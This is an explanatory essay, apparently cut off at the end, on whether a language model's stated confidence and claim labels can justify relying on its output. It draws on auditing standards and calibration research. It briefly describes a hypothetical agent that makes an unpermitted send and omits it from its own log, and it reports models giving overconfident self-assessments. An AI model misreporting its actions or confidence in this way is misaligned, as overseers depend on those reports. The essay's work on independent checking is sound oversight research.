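# A language model's stated confidence and claim labels as evidence that its output is reliable

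## What it means for a model's report about itself to count as control evidence

People who use language models often ask the model to grade its own work, either by giving a percentage of confidence or by labeling each claim, for example as "verified", "inferred" or "unknown". Accurate grades would save a great deal of checking, but inaccurate ones would make users more likely to miss wrong answers. How far users can rely on these grades depends partly on the models and partly on how much to trust evidence that comes from the party being assessed. Auditors have long faced the same problem, since much of what they learn about a company's accounts comes from the company.

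Take an invented case. A firm wants to leave a supply contract early. It gives a model the contract files, asks how much notice it has to give, and tells the model to label every claim. The answer comes back:

> Either party can end the contract on 60 days' notice (verified). The notice has to go to the supplier's Dublin office (inferred). It is unknown whether the 2024 amendment changed the notice period. My overall confidence is 90%.

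The answer reads like the work of a careful junior lawyer, but a model that never opened the contract could produce the same four sentences. Most readers will take "verified" to mean that the model found the clause, "inferred" to mean that it worked out the address from something else in the files, and 90% to mean that about nine in ten answers like this are right. All of that may be true, but readers can't tell from the answer alone.

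### Language models, self-reports and controls

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that predicts which piece of text comes next. Developers build one in two phases, which Šekrst describes in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from books, code and web pages, training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text). At that stage it may well answer a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on a much smaller set of example dialogues (around 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion in Šekrst's example), and commonly then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer.

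The model produces the words "overall confidence: 90%" the same way it produces the words about the notice period, by predicting them token by token. As Šekrst points out, nobody in post-training inspects the model's internal states, so nobody can check its statements against them.

A self-report is any statement a model generates about its own output, knowledge or work. The 90% figure, the three labels and an AI agent's log of its own actions are all self-reports. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence.

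A control is a procedure that prevents errors, or detects them before anyone relies on the output. The term comes from auditing, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, divides them into preventive controls, which keep an error or fraud from happening, and detective controls, which find one that has already happened. For the contract answer, software that lets the model quote only clauses it has retrieved would be a preventive control. Having a paralegal compare each answer with the contract before it goes out would be a detective control.

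Control evidence is evidence good enough to justify accepting an output or to show that a control worked. The labels above would count as control evidence if a manager could reasonably send the termination letter based on them.

A model's self-report can carry some information about whether its output is reliable and still be far too weak to justify relying on that output.

### How much information a label carries

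The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. Arbital's online explainer *Likelihood ratio* illustrates it with a murder case. If Professor Plum would have used a knife 25% of the time and Mrs White 5% of the time, then finding a knife favours Plum over White by five to one. A detective would multiply their earlier odds of Plum against White by five. Doctors use the same calculation to work out how much a positive test should change a diagnosis.

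For a claim label the sum looks like this:

odds that the claim is right, given the label = odds before the label × (share of right claims that get the label ÷ share of wrong claims that get it)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of a model's claims are right, so the odds that any given claim is right start at 9 to 1. Suppose also that the model marks 80% of its right claims "verified", and 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, so a "verified" label raises the odds to 12 to 1, and the probability that the claim is right from 90% to about 92%.

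If an outside check replaces the label, such as a paralegal who compares each claim with the contract and passes 80% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 16. The odds that a passed claim is right become 144 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

| Group of claims | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Model marks "verified" | 720 | 60 | 92% |
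| Model does not mark "verified" | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Outside check passes | 720 | 5 | 99% |
| Outside check fails | 180 | 95 | 65% |

The model's label and the outside check approve the same number of right claims, but the label lets through 60 wrong ones and the check only 5. The accuracy of "verified" claims alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful the label is. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 92% of "verified" claims are right, but 90% of all the claims, labeled or not, are right. On harder material, where only half the claims are right, 57% of the claims approved by the same label would be right, compared with 94% of those approved by the same outside check.

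A stated percentage works in the same way, with a separate ratio for each level of confidence. Calibration is the further property that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given at "90%" are right nine times in ten.

Some self-reports have a ratio of exactly one, so they carry no information on the point at issue. One example is a model that marks every claim "verified". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes another, in which an agent needs permission for what it sends. The agent's log would be the same whether it made only permitted sends or also made one without permission and left it out, so the log can't help anyone decide whether the agent kept to its permissions. A gateway that independently recorded the agent's sends would show the extra one. Together with a complete and independent list of permissions, that record would disprove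 the claim that the agent kept to its permissions.

Philosophers who study testimony make the related point that a speaker's remark is evidence about the weather only if the weather is one of the reasons for the remark. Šekrst applies this to machines and adds that the statement must be about the machine that produces it. Šekrst focuses on what models say about being conscious. In small open models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, the stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues that developers added later. This suggests that the denial is mostly evidence of what was in the dialogues. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the worry to confidence, since a model that writes "I am uncertain about this answer" may only be repeating how people, or earlier AI systems, write in similar contexts. Even a true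 statement can have this problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model, which it may do merely because training taught it the phrase.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and causally tied to what they describe. A control can be useful without meeting that standard. Suppose a model has learned that claims about standard contract terms tend to be right, and so labels right claims "verified" at a higher rate than wrong ones. The ratio of those rates is above one, so the label is of some use even if the model has not examined its own state. But the link might hold only for standard contracts, in which case a firm that measured the ratio on those could not apply it to an unusual,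 heavily amended one.

### Whether the information is enough to rely on

Likelihoodists, who belong to a school of thought in statistics, would stop at this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they hold that statisticians should concern themselves only with whether evidence raises or lowers the support for one hypothesis over another. But the manager has to decide whether to send the termination letter, and at 92%, about one "verified" claim in thirteen is wrong.

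Auditors face a version of this decision in every engagement. A company's managers sign a letter of "written representations" confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions. The international standard on these representations is ISA 580, and Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) publishes a conforming text, *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018). Under ASA 580, written representations are necessary evidence, but "they do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Even reliable representations do not change the nature or extent of the other evidence the auditor has to obtain.

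The AUASB text gives several reasons to ask for the letter even though it can't stand on its own. An auditor can't conclude that management has provided everything without asking whether it has. Some facts, such as what managers intend to do with an asset, may be impossible to establish without their word. A written request may also make managers think harder, and a refusal to sign or a change to the wording may alert the auditor to a problem. The letter also has to come from people who know the subject. A guide to ISA 580 by ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, warns that statements by people with little knowledge of the matter, or little interest in it, have no value as evidence.

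Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Someone checking a model's claims about a contract therefore needs to be able to understand the contract and to read it themselves, rather than take the model's word for what it contains. Under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so asking the model "are you sure?" five times would not make up for the weakness of its own report.

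PCAOB guidance ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people), observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance (doing the procedure again oneself). Inquiry alone can't support a conclusion. The ranking fits the contract answer quite well. Asking the model whether it read the clause is inquiry, checking an independent record of which files it opened is inspection, and opening the contract to find the clause is re-performance, which takes about two minutes. Under the same standard, an auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of known errors, so three months of contract answers with no known errors would not show that the labels work.

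*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is too strong under current auditing standards, which treat a representation as evidence, though not sufficient evidence on its own. It may become less of an exaggeration under revisions proposed by the international standard-setter and summarised in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it. The auditor would also have to evaluate its reliability, using whichever attributes matter in the case, including accuracy, completeness and absence of bias. A bare "verified" label that nobody had tested would then not count as audit evidence. The difference matters little in practice, because on either view the label alone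 isn't enough to justify the decision.

In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits, which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four kinds of activity that lead to appropriate confidence in the quality of a tool's output, and the tool's report about its own output is not one of them. The four are system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

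### Where the comparison with auditing strains

The comparison holds in the most important respect, because management and the model both report on their own work, and either report can be sincere, fluent and wrong. It is weaker in other respects.

A finance director's signature on a representation carries weight partly because a director who signs a false one can lose their job and may end up in court. A model has no legal liability and nothing to lose, so on this count its report that something is "verified" deserves less weight than a manager's. Responsibility stays with the people who use the model. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' body ACCA, notes that the human auditor is always accountable and that the FRC's guidance doesn't change this.

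The word "necessary" also applies poorly to a model's report about itself. Auditors need management's statements because some things, especially intentions, may leave no other evidence. But anyone who can open the contract can check the notice period without relying on the model's statement, and an independent record of the model's file access can show which documents it opened.

The last difference favours the model, because its reports can be tested thousands of times. An auditor gets one representation letter for an audit and can't rerun the year to see whether management would have signed something else. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, collected repeated reports of mood and attention from eight models. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations, which gave 8,000 responses in total. After every response, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to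 9. They then removed the question and the rating before continuing the conversation, a step that isn't possible with a human witness.

Martorell and Bianchi compared a model's ratings of its own affective states with probes, which are readings of internal activity that separate, say, happy responses from sad ones. Even in the cases where rating and probe had a statistically significant correlation, the probe reading from before the question explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. A reading taken just after the question explained 13.6% in the cases where that correlation was significant. The question itself had shifted the internal state, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. Ratings of confidence in a factual claim may do better or worse than these affective ratings. But Martorell and Bianchi could measure how weak the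 self-reports were, which an auditor can't do with a signed letter.

Testing on this scale gives some reason to question the rule that reliable representations don't change what other evidence is needed. Suppose a firm tested "verified" against the true contents of several thousand contracts and found a ratio of 16. The label would then be worth as much as the paralegal, at least on similar contracts, and it would be odd to give it no weight. Auditing has a partial precedent in PCAOB rules, which let auditors use benchmarking for fully automated controls in later years' audits because such controls generally don't break down through human failure. But a language model is less stable than a payroll calculation. In Šekrst's experiments, removing the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak changed the models' reports about themselves more than any rewording of the question did.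 A ratio of 16 would therefore apply only to the model, way of asking and kind of contract tested. The firm would also be trusting the label because of its own checks against the contracts, not because of the model's word.

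## How stated confidence is scored against outcomes

Testing a model's stated percentages requires knowing theerror-free pairing of each answer's stated confidence with whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks already supply what is needed for this comparison, but few developers publish it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found the comparison in none of them. A firm will therefore usually have to measure for itself how often its own model's answers are right when the stated confidence is 90%.

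### Asking for the number

The simplest method is to ask for the answer and the confidence together. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared this with asking for the probability in a second turn, after the answer. They also had the model choose a phrase instead of a number, from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate call, in which the model saw the question and its own answer again and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which counted as 5% to 95%.

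Anyone deciding whether to give a model a task needs a confidence estimate before the work starts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for such estimates on short coding tasks. They had to turn off hidden reasoning in some models, which could otherwise have used it to solve the whole task before giving an estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used longer coding tasks and asked for estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after it. The estimates came from a separate agent that ran on the same model and could read the code but not change it.

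A model's confidence means different things before and after it answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that the particular answer it has just given is right. If a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten, 60% is the correct figure before it starts. Once it has answered, that answer is either right or wrong, and a well-informed estimate should move towards 100% or 0%. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), confidence stated after the answer scored somewhat better than confidence stated before it. Kaddour and colleagues, however, found a weak tendency for confidence stated beforehand to better separate successes from failures. A good score for one way of asking is therefore a weak guide to the score for another.

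Models also mostly use a few values on the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

### A hundred open conjectures

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told the model to pick only conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, by a proof or a counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half had to be fairly obscure and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture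 a probability, and the same model family worked on all 100 until September 1, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

The researchers then removed 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. The model had answered the other two only because the problems as written left out an intended condition. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 0.617, which amounts to a forecast of about 54 solutions. It resolved 9, or 10.3%.

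### Calibration and expected calibration error

In symbols, a model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence p:

P(right | stated confidence = p) = p

Since few answers share exactly the same number, testers usually sort them into bands and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, with each band weighted by its size:

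ECE = Σ over bands (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in band − share right in band|

For the 87 conjectures, multiplying the number of problems in each band by their average stated probability gives the number of solutions the model should have found if its confidence were accurate.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solutions implied | Solutions found | Difference |
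|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.05 | 2 | 20.05 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.80 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.31 | 3 | 9.31 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.60 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The differences add up to 44.66, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. On average, the model's confidence was 51 percentage points away from its success rate.

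The choice of bands makes no difference here, because the model was overconfident in every band, so the ECE is the gap between 61.7% and 10.3%. In other cases the choice can matter a lot. If a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others in the same band, the errors cancel and the ECE comes out too low. If a model gives the same two or three confidence values for most answers, most bands are nearly empty and the estimate is unreliable. Definitions of ECE also vary. Tian and colleagues square the gaps before averaging them, so their figures are not comparable with the 0.513.

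A more basic weakness of ECE, as Finlay and colleagues point out, is that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't show which answers are wrong. A forecaster who put 10.3% on each of the 87 conjectures would have had a perfect ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bands. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

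Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, the model gave two conjectures 85% each. It proved one, an identity in the theory of surfaces, which adds (0.85 − 1)², or about 0.02, to the sum. For the other, about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, it reduced the problem to two simpler conditions but could not prove them, which adds (0.85 − 0)², or about 0.72.

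Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being solved. The expected score for stating q is 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q², which is 0.34 at q = 60%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%, its lowest point. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, since a forecaster can bring it close to zero by stating the average accuracy for every problem.

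The model's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351. Assigning 50% to every conjecture, which requires no knowledge of geometry, would have scored better, at 0.25. Assigning 10.3%, the actual success rate, to every conjecture would have scored 0.093. That second comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the success rate in advance, but a rough guess of 20% would have scored 0.10.

### Discrimination and AUROC

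Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall. Psychologists draw the same distinction when they study how people judge their own performance. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the overall level of confidence "bias" and the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones "sensitivity". A person can have high bias and low sensitivity, or the reverse.

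The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one), with ties counting half

The 9 solved and 78 unsolved conjectures make 702 pairs, each with one solved and one unsolved conjecture. The solved one had the higher stated probability in about 501 of them, counting each tie as half, which gives the study's AUROC of 0.714. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

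AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. The table below compares the model's probabilities with the two constant forecasts and with the model's probabilities after subtracting 50 points from each, so that 85% becomes 35%.

| Forecast for the 87 conjectures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated probabilities | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
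| 50% on everything | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 10.3% on everything | 0 | 0.093 | 0.5 |
| The model's probabilities minus 50 points | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.714 |

The top and bottom rows rank the problems identically. The numbers in the top row are useless as probabilities, because they imply 54 solutions and the model found 9, but they are of some use as a ranking. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Ratings that high went to 4 of the 9 solved problems and 13 of the 78 unsolved ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises the chance of success from 10% to 24%. A mathematician could reasonably start with those 17 conjectures, while expecting to fail on most of them.

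The bottom row also shows that the ranking adds only a little. Even after a correction made with hindsight, the model's numbers have a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.093 for a flat 10.3% (lower is better).

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for people who deploy models. That seems right for someone deciding whether to accept a single answer, like the manager with the termination letter, who has nothing to rank it against. But the order matters more for someone who has a hundred answers and time to check twenty. AUROC also depends on the difficulty of the task. Fleming and Lau note that the same person appears to have better sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one, so an AUROC from trivia questions doesn't carry over to research mathematics.

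### How firm the two findings are

The overconfidence is hard to doubt. With 9 successes in 87, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, well below 61.7%. The overconfidence also doesn't depend on which problems the researchers removed, since the ECE is still 0.494 on the original 100 with 13 counted as solved.

There is much less evidence for the ranking. It rests on only nine successes, and some of them are related. Two came from one argument about magnetic fields on surfaces, and three more came from another shared line of analysis. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems by resampling them in groups, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906. That interval includes 0.5, so the order could be due to chance. Almost all the evidence also comes from the obscure half of the list. The better-known half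 had only one success, to which the model had given 50%, the lowest probability allowed.

The study also does not specify how many attempts or how much computation each conjecture received. If the model made more attempts or used more computation on the conjectures it judged promising, it would have solved more of them even if its initial judgments had no predictive value, and the AUROC would reflect that extra effort.

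The model also chose the problems itself. It included none that it rated below 50%, so the study can't show whether it would give low probabilities to problems it had almost no chance of solving. With that 50% minimum and a success rate of 10.3%, no set of permitted probabilities could have been well calibrated. A model that selects problems by its estimated chance of success will also tend to pick ones where the estimate is too high, so the gap between stated confidence and success rate might be smaller on a list chosen by someone else. The success rate might be lower too. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which it did not choose, although that test used different problems, a different budget and a different variant of the model.

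### How Lean supplied the right answers

An open conjecture has no known answer to compare a solution against, so the researchers checked the model's solutions in two ways. A separate copy of the model first reviewed each one. Because that review still relied on a model's judgment, the researchers also checked every solution in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The kernel accepted all nine solutions, along with four others that the study does not count as successes, in about 13,000 lines of code with no steps left unproved.

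Lean's kernel checks a proof of the statement as written in Lean, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including theorems with contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of several thousand formal problem statements, have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

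Khaitan and colleagues therefore also checked the statements themselves. One model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, and an independent judge compared the result with the original. The check caught errors, such as an early draft in which the Lean version had dropped part of a conclusion. The researchers corrected it, and all thirteen statements eventually passed.

Those thirteen include the two answers that exploited missing conditions. One of the problems involved an equation with an adjustable parameter, and its wording allowed the parameter to be zero, which makes the equation hold automatically and rule nothing out. The model's counterexample was valid, the Lean proof was sound and the Lean statement matched the written problem, but the written problem wasn't the intended one. The researchers had to notice this themselves and remove both answers.

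The proofs also leave out some of the mathematics. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain much of the geometry these conjectures rely on, so the files for all nine successes state some established facts as assumptions or build them into definitions. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and for these files it lists only the three standard ones. But "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (2026) explains that this list omits assumptions written into the theorem as hypotheses, so someone has to read the statement to find them. Lean also can't show that a result is new, and the study doesn't establish that the researchers searched the literature in a uniform way for every success.

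If any of the nine failed on one of these grounds, the model would be even more overconfident. The effect on the ranking is harder to predict. On the 92 conjectures that were still open when the model gave its probabilities, counting the two exploited answers as successes lowers the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660.

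## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

In a 2026 study, two recent models stated clearly higher confidence for their right answers than for their wrong ones on ordinary trivia questions. In another study from the same year, open models from four families stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right, on a set of questions that included invented people and events. The difference in questions probably explains more of this conflict than the difference in models.

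### The early research

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that developers can teach models to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that a chat model's stated confidence can be a better guide than its token probability, the probability the model assigned to the text it produced. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested more widely and found systematic overconfidence, large effects from wording, and no way of asking that worked best everywhere.

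### Trivia and multiple-choice questions

Meyer and colleagues' own experiment produced some of the most favorable results for stated confidence. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of quiz questions, and asked each model for a short answer and its confidence in that answer. After correcting the marking, they kept 99 questions, of which DeepSeek got 90 right and Sonnet 91. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, both close to the perfect score of 1.

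The stated confidence levels were also useful as probabilities. DeepSeek's had a Brier score of 0.042 (lower is better), compared with 0.083 for always forecasting its overall accuracy. Sonnet's had a score of 0.049, compared with 0.074.

But these figures rest on nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. If DeepSeek had made one more error and stated higher confidence for it than for any right answer, its AUROC would have dropped to 0.86. An AUROC of 0.86 is still good, but a firm that wants to know how often confident answers are wrong needs to see many more than nine wrong answers.

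Meyer and colleagues also tested longer text by having DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Sonnet then compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidence. After the researchers corrected Sonnet's verdicts, the articles supported 83 claims, contradicted 5 and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, and one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%. The AUROC was still 0.884, so the contradicted claims mostly had lower confidence than the supported ones, although five are too few to prove much. A more practical problem is that few readers would take "83%" next to a claim as a warning.

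ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, covered more models and harder questions. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private, so that they could not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning and a quarter tested precise arithmetic. Another quarter asked for a word at a particular place in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest asked about things a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

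Fifteen models answered every question three times. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

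The best models nearly tied with the human partly because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was a little over a quarter lower. The volunteer got only 70.5% right, so the same approach would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual score was half that. The volunteer knew fewer of the answers but had a better idea of which ones were right, though this is only one person.

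### Invented people and misleading texts

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, got the opposite result from Meyer and colleagues. They tested models from four open families (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). The models in their main experiment had 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions included some about common facts, some about true but unlikely facts, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings, and some about things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

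When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were in their answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models were moderately confident about facts they knew and less confident on questions nobody could answer, such as when it will rain next Thursday. They were most confident when they supplied details about made-up things that sounded real.

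This result's reliability is hard to judge because Mason and Anand do not report the number of questions, the scale the models used or how each model did. An inverted signal can still be informative. If the AUROC were consistently 0.28, reversing the scale would raise it to 0.72. But the signal could mislead people who don't know that the scale is inverted, or who assume that it stays inverted on other kinds of question.

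As an alternative, Mason and Anand propose token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is low when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. They tested it on 200 questions, half of them answerable, and got an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence, because it measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

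Mason and Anand then simulated a reviewer with time to check 30% of the outputs. With no checking, 75.8% of the outputs were acceptable, meaning the model had either answered correctly or declined to answer an unanswerable question. Choosing which outputs to check by entropy raised this to 90.2%, and choosing by length raised it to 87.6%. They did not try choosing by stated confidence, so the experiment can't show how much better entropy would be than stated confidence. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models' invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand also contradict themselves about invented answers in general, describing them as high in entropy in one place and low in another.

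A model's stated confidence can be closer to its actual accuracy than its token probabilities are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two measures on 554 decisions that GPT-4.1 made about where to place things in an image-based task. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.648 and token probability 0.644, so they were about equally good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. But stated confidence averaged 55%, close to GPT-4.1's accuracy of 53%, while token probability averaged 97%.

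The confidence that larger and newer models state can also fail to indicate whether their answers are correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a casual one about hockey tickets.

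Lee measured the correlation between stated confidence and correctness over several hundred responses from each model. Only Claude Fable 5 had a statistically significant positive correlation, and it was weak, at 0.12. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, it was negative, between −0.14 and −0.27, so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. In the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88% but got only 23% of its matches right, less than the 33% expected from guessing.

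However, all of those responses were about the same three texts, so the correlations depend heavily on which text a model was most confident about. Lee also used texts whose style suggests the wrong age. The study is good evidence that stated confidence can mislead when the most obvious clue is misleading, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

### Models that underrate themselves

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was underconfident. It got 94% of its matches right in the basic version of Lee's task but stated an average confidence of 67%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested three of the same models on a quiz about charts and tables shown as images.

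| Model | Charts: right | Charts: stated | Authors' ages: right | Authors' ages: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 89% | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 98% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 98% | 76% | 87% |

On both tests, Claude was underconfident, Gemini was overconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The match was close on the authors' ages, but GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence there had no detectable relationship with which answers were right, so it didn't help in judging any single answer.

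The Gemini figure for charts warrants some caution because Gemini oddly got only 68% of the one-step questions right but 93% of the two-step ones. Sánchez also audited the automatic grader used in the study's main test and found that several of the study's conclusions depended on that grader.

In that main test, which resembles the contract example, models searched a folder of mostly irrelevant financial documents for answers that needed up to five linked look-ups. They got between 68% and 81% right and, according to Sánchez, stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

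Underconfidence can also do harm. Investors often backtest a trading strategy, which means trying it on past data. If a language model makes the predictions and already knows what happened, the test means little. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) therefore tested models on 2,226 dated facts, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions, and also required them to say whether they knew the answer or were guessing.

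GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61% right, compared with about 27% expected by chance. An investor who believed these claims would have treated many outcomes as unknown to the model when it had learned them. Nie also found the reverse error, in which a model sometimes claimed to know facts from up to seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended.

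Recent models seem to underrate their general abilities too. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) had models estimate their own scores on an AI capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same estimate for itself as Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the small change came when a model worked out where its training data ended and concluded that it must have been released after that date.

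Variengien suggests that the estimates come more from descriptions of older models in the training text than from the models' own performance. These were quick experiments, and a model that rates its general ability low can still be overconfident about a particular task, the kind of overconfidence ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra showed on the open conjectures.

### Stronger models

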